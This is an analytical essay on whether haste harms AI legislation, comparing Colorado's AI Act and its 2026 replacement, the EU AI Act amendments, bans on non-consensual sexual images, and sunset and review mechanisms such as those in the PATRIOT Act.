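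The legislature used that time badly. Its 2025 session ended with neither a fix nor a delay (KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers leave Capitol with the clock still ticking on AI law* (2025)). In August, Polis added the AI law to a special session he had called mainly to close a budget gap. The law drew four competing bills and over 150 lobbyists, according to Simon's *Colorado's AI Act*. Negotiators reached a tentative deal on a Sunday, but it collapsed the next day, mainly over how liable AI companies should be when their products discriminate. Legislators changed only the start date, to 30 June 2026 (KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers abandon special session effort to tweak AI law* (2025)).

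On 9 April 2026 xAI sued to stop the law. The Justice Department (2026) asked to join the suit two weeks later, arguing that Colorado violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintended differences between groups while excusing discrimination meant to increase diversity. Colorado joined the other parties in asking for a pause, and on 27 April a magistrate judge suspended enforcement until the court had ruled on xAI's request for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

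Rodriguez introduced a replacement on 1 May. The Senate passed it 34 to 1, the House passed it 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on 14 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The bill took only 13 days from introduction to signature, with a start date approaching and a federal lawsuit pending, but a task force convened by the governor had already worked on the subject for six months. The bill included many of the task force's recommendations, according to the Colorado House Democrats' *House Passes Bill to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*. The lawsuit may have hurried the vote, but it began too late to have shaped most of the text.

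The replacement removes the duty to prevent discrimination and the required impact assessments, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains. Suppose a company's hiring software marks down applicants from some mostly Hispanic neighbourhoods. Under the 2024 Act, the company would have had to check for this bias, check again every year, and tell the attorney general within 90 days of finding it. Under the new law, a rejected applicant gets a plain explanation of the software's role, and may correct false data and ask a person to reconsider. Her address is accurate, so she has nothing to correct, and a person who reviews only her file is unlikely to notice a pattern across thousands.

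She can still sue under older discrimination law, and the replacement settles who would pay. Courts will divide the blame between the software's developer and the company that used it, according to a legislative staff summary, Vivek (2026), in *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence*. That question had sunk the deal in August 2025, so the extra months helped resolve it. But the near-unanimous vote came only after the most demanding duty had been removed, much as happened with Idaho's law on risk-assessment software in 2019.

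### The EU AI Act and its early amendment

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU's institutions signed it on 13 June 2024, according to EUR-Lex. Those three years gave negotiators time to address a large gap. The original proposal sorted AI systems mainly by intended use, so software that ranks job applicants would be high-risk and a spam filter would not. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, fitted that scheme poorly because the same model can rank applicants, write a poem or draft a phishing email. Negotiators added separate duties for makers of general-purpose models, with extra testing and incident reporting for the most capable ones. If the EU had finished the Act in 18 months, the law would probably have needed a major amendment almost immediately.

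It needed a substantial one anyway. The Commission proposed amendments on 19 November 2025, as the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) records. They took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the rules on high-risk systems were due to start, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) is fairly frank about the reasons:

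- The technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late, and so were the national bodies meant to supervise them.
- The definition of a "safety component" was so unclear that harmless features of a product might have counted as high-risk.
- Every company that used AI had to ensure that its staff understood it, which was unsuitable for many small firms. They now have to take measures to support such learning.
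- Two articles on how companies should check their systems did not match.

The rules for high-risk systems will now start in December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*. People blame haste for drafting faults such as unclear definitions and mismatched articles, but these faults survived three years of negotiation. More time spent on the text would not have solved the separate problem of late standards, because the text depended on work by other people that had barely started.

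| Question | Colorado, 2024 | Colorado, 2026 | EU rules on high-risk AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | AI in decisions on jobs, loans, housing and the like, with a very broad definition of AI | Software that uses personal data and materially influences such decisions | Listed uses and safety parts of products, with one definition since rewritten |
| Trigger | Supplying or using a high-risk system | Using the software, with fuller duties after an adverse decision | Putting a system on the market or into use |
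| Duty | Reasonable care against discrimination, with listed steps | Notice, explanation, correction of data, human review | Detailed checks that rely on late standards |
| Exceptions | Small firms, and many banks and insurers | Firms that already comply with certain other laws | Research and military uses, among others |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only, up to $20,000 per violation | Attorney general only, with 60 days to fix a violation until 2030 | National authorities, some of them set up late |
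| Correction | More than 20 months before the start | Attorney general's rules due by January 2027 | Regular reviews |

### One shock, two bans

One rule in the European amendment did follow a shock. After the Grok scandal, negotiators added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. They reached a provisional agreement in May 2026, about four months after the scandal and in the same week that Governor Walz signed Minnesota's ban.

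| | Minnesota | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Consent of the person shown | Makes no difference | Takes the image outside the ban |
| Medical uses | Not exempt | Allowed with consent, and in emergencies without it |
| A general tool that users misuse | Its owner is liable, even with good safeguards | Its provider is liable only if such images are foreseeable and reproducible and reasonable safeguards are missing |
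| Swimwear and underwear | Largely covered | Not covered if intimate parts stay hidden |

The EU's version avoids nearly every fault that xAI alleges in Minnesota's. Its weakness is that it doesn't cover pictures of people in bikinis, which were many of the pictures that caused the outcry. The ban applies only from December 2026, so nobody knows yet what regulators will count as a reasonable safeguard.

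Speed can't explain the difference between the two bans. The EU's drafters added to an existing statute with its own vocabulary, and they had to justify the ban under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The amendment was mostly meant to reduce burdens on companies, so industry was already involved. In Minnesota, hardly anyone in the legislature argued for exceptions. Among these cases, this comparison is the best evidence that who takes part matters more than how many weeks a law takes to pass, though the two legislatures differ in many other ways.

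### Why famous failures mislead

The usual examples of hasty laws come to mind because they went badly and followed memorable scandals. People rarely write books about dull laws that failed slowly.

The figures in this table are invented. They describe 40 laws, 25 of them passed quickly after a scandal.

| | Laws | Badly designed | Share badly designed | Badly designed and famous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
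| Fast | 25 | 10 | 40% | 8 |
| Slow | 15 | 6 | 40% | 1 |
| All | 40 | 16 | 40% | 9 |

Speed makes no difference here, because 40% of the fast laws and 40% of the slow ones are badly designed. Somebody who collects famous failures will find nine, eight of them fast, and may conclude that haste causes bad law. Even a researcher who finds all 16 bad laws will see that ten of them, or 63%, were fast, but only because 63% of all the laws were fast. To test whether haste matters, the sample has to include the good laws too.

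Forty laws would also be too few. If the true rate were 40% in both groups, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.4 × 0.6/25 + 0.4 × 0.6/15) = 0.16, or 16 percentage points. Chance alone would often produce a gap that big, so a study could be fairly confident only about gaps of roughly 30 points or more.

A study could start from every AI law that American states have passed, including the 131 passed in 2024. For each law, researchers would record both clocks, any focusing event, the date of the earliest similar text, and who opposed it. Separate coders who did not know how fast each law passed would score the six design questions. Researchers would then track each law's outcomes over a fixed period, say five years, because older laws have had longer to fail. Outcomes would include court defeats, enforcement cases, and amendments sorted into repairs, retreats and responses to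 new technology. The sorting matters because one bill can both repair and weaken a law, as Colorado's repeal did when it fixed a vague definition and removed a protection.

The study should also count bills that never passed. The Kids Online Safety Act has had four years of careful work but protects nobody because it has not passed, and a sample of enacted laws would miss this drawback of slowness.

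*Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) has already used part of this method to code 49 AI governance documents from 19 states. It recorded each document's date, whether it was binding, and whether it gave a duty to an agency or a right to a person. In North Carolina, the state it studied most closely, agencies had to give notice when they used AI, but the people affected had no right they could invoke. The paper shows how to code laws, but not whether speed matters, because it did not measure how fast each document was written.

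### How long laws last

Political scientists have studied what happens to laws after they pass, but have seldom considered how quickly those laws were passed. Some federal laws stay as enacted, while later Congresses strengthen or weaken others soon after passage. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, trace the difference to conditions when a law passes, especially whether one party controls both Congress and the presidency and how much the House and Senate disagree. According to a grant abstract for their follow-up project, reproduced on Grantome, scholars have "little understanding" of why some laws soon need substantial amendment.

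In a chapter of *Living Legislation* (University of Chicago Press), Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell studied when federal programmes ended between 1971 and 2003. They found that a programme is more likely to end when the party balance in Congress has moved away from what it was when the programme was created. Jordan Ragusa and Nate Birkhead found that repeals are most likely when a united party returns to power after a long time in the minority.

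These findings mostly concern large, partisan laws, so applying them to AI statutes takes some guesswork. But if laws are usually repealed because their opponents gain power, the Take It Down Act, which passed 409 to 2, is fairly safe even if it has faults, since no party will campaign on repealing it. Colorado's Act had organised opponents, who forced the legislature to revisit it repeatedly. Near-unanimous laws may therefore be less likely to get repaired, even if they are no worse designed to begin with.

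### The PATRIOT Act's expiry dates

Romano proposed requiring Congress to reconsider emergency laws. The usual way to do this is a sunset clause, and the best-known test is the USA PATRIOT Act, which President George W. Bush signed 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Congress was uneasy enough about 16 of the act's surveillance powers to set them to expire at the end of 2005.

| Deadline | What Congress did |
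|---|---|
| December 2005 | Passed two short extensions, then made 14 of the 16 powers permanent in March 2006 |
| December 2009 | Renewed the remaining powers for two months, then for a year |
| February 2011 | Renewed them for three months, then for four years |
| June 2015 | Let them lapse for a day, then renewed them with major limits |
| December 2019 | Extended them to March 2020, then let them lapse |

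The renewals of 2010 and 2011 support the objection that renewing laws with sunsets becomes routine. Congress changed nothing of substance, and it passed the one-year renewal of February 2010 in a bill that had begun as a Medicare payment measure. The public did not know at the time that the National Security Agency was using one of the powers, section 215, to collect records of most Americans' phone calls with a secret court's approval.

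Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed in June 2013 that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. A government privacy board then reported that it could find no case in which the records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. When the law next came up for renewal in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection. The sunset helped because members who wanted to keep the law unchanged had to vote to renew it. But two earlier deadlines had passed without effect, when nobody outside the government knew how officials were using the power.

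The powers in the last entry of the table lapsed in 2020 because the House, the Senate and President Trump could not agree on terms, not because Congress had decided they were useless. A law with a sunset clause expires if legislators fail to renew it, whatever its merits.

That is tolerable for a surveillance power, because a lapse leaves people with more privacy. It would be much worse for the Take It Down Act's removal duty. If Congress deadlocked over an unrelated clause, victims would lose their right to have images removed within 48 hours. And unless platforms had published figures on requests and wrongful removals, members of Congress would have no more evidence than they had in 2010.

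### Reviews, rules, delays and trials

A mandatory review requires someone to examine a law by a set date but leaves the law in force. When Congress renewed the PATRIOT Act in 2006, it ordered the Justice Department's inspector general to audit several surveillance powers. In 2007 he reported that the FBI had often misused national security letters, which demand records without a judge's approval, and the bureau tightened its procedures. The EU's ban on sexual fakes also formally rests on a review, since the AI Act requires regular reconsideration of its list of forbidden practices. The scandal made the ban urgent, but because of the review clause, nobody had to argue about whether the list could be changed. A review is weaker than a sunset in that a legislature can ignore the report.

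Delegation lets an agency fix details without a new vote. The FTC did this informally when it advised platforms on removal requests. Colorado has asked its attorney general to write rules for the replacement law by 1 January 2027, the same day its duties begin. The US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the duties, and noted that the attorney general's department was offering only a promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" (Crenshaw 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). Consumer groups led by EPIC, a privacy organisation, asked for stronger rules. Delegation therefore moves the lobbying to officials who must publish drafts and take comments.

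California has used the same tool for longer. In 2020 its voters told an agency to regulate automated decisions, and the resulting rules also start on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls the original provision "essentially a placeholder". The rules define precisely when a human is really involved in a decision, which a legislature might never have managed, but they took six years.

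Delayed start dates are the most common way to repair AI laws, with mixed results. They kept both Colorado and the EU from enforcing rules that nobody was ready for. But they also gave opponents a series of dates to organise around, and a law that hasn't taken effect has few defenders because nobody has benefited from it yet. Colorado's law lost its central duty during the "ample time" that Polis cited. A delay also provides no evidence of how a law works in practice, because nobody is following it yet.

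A trial law produces evidence of how well a measure works. In 2023 France let the police test AI software that scans security cameras for events such as crowd surges. The trial could run until the end of March 2025, with an independent evaluation. The evaluators found that results varied widely and that the software was poor at spotting abandoned bags. Parliament still voted to extend the trial by two years, in a bill on transport security, but the Constitutional Council struck out the extension because it had no real connection with the rest of the bill.

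The French trial and the renewals of 2010 and 2011 show that an expiry date makes legislators vote again without making them use what they have learned. Expiry also favours groups that can afford to lobby each time. Technology companies were able to send many lobbyists to the Colorado Capitol in August 2025, a year after losing the first vote. If the Take It Down Act expired every few years, the victims' families who were the main force behind it would have to repeat their testimony each time to keep it.
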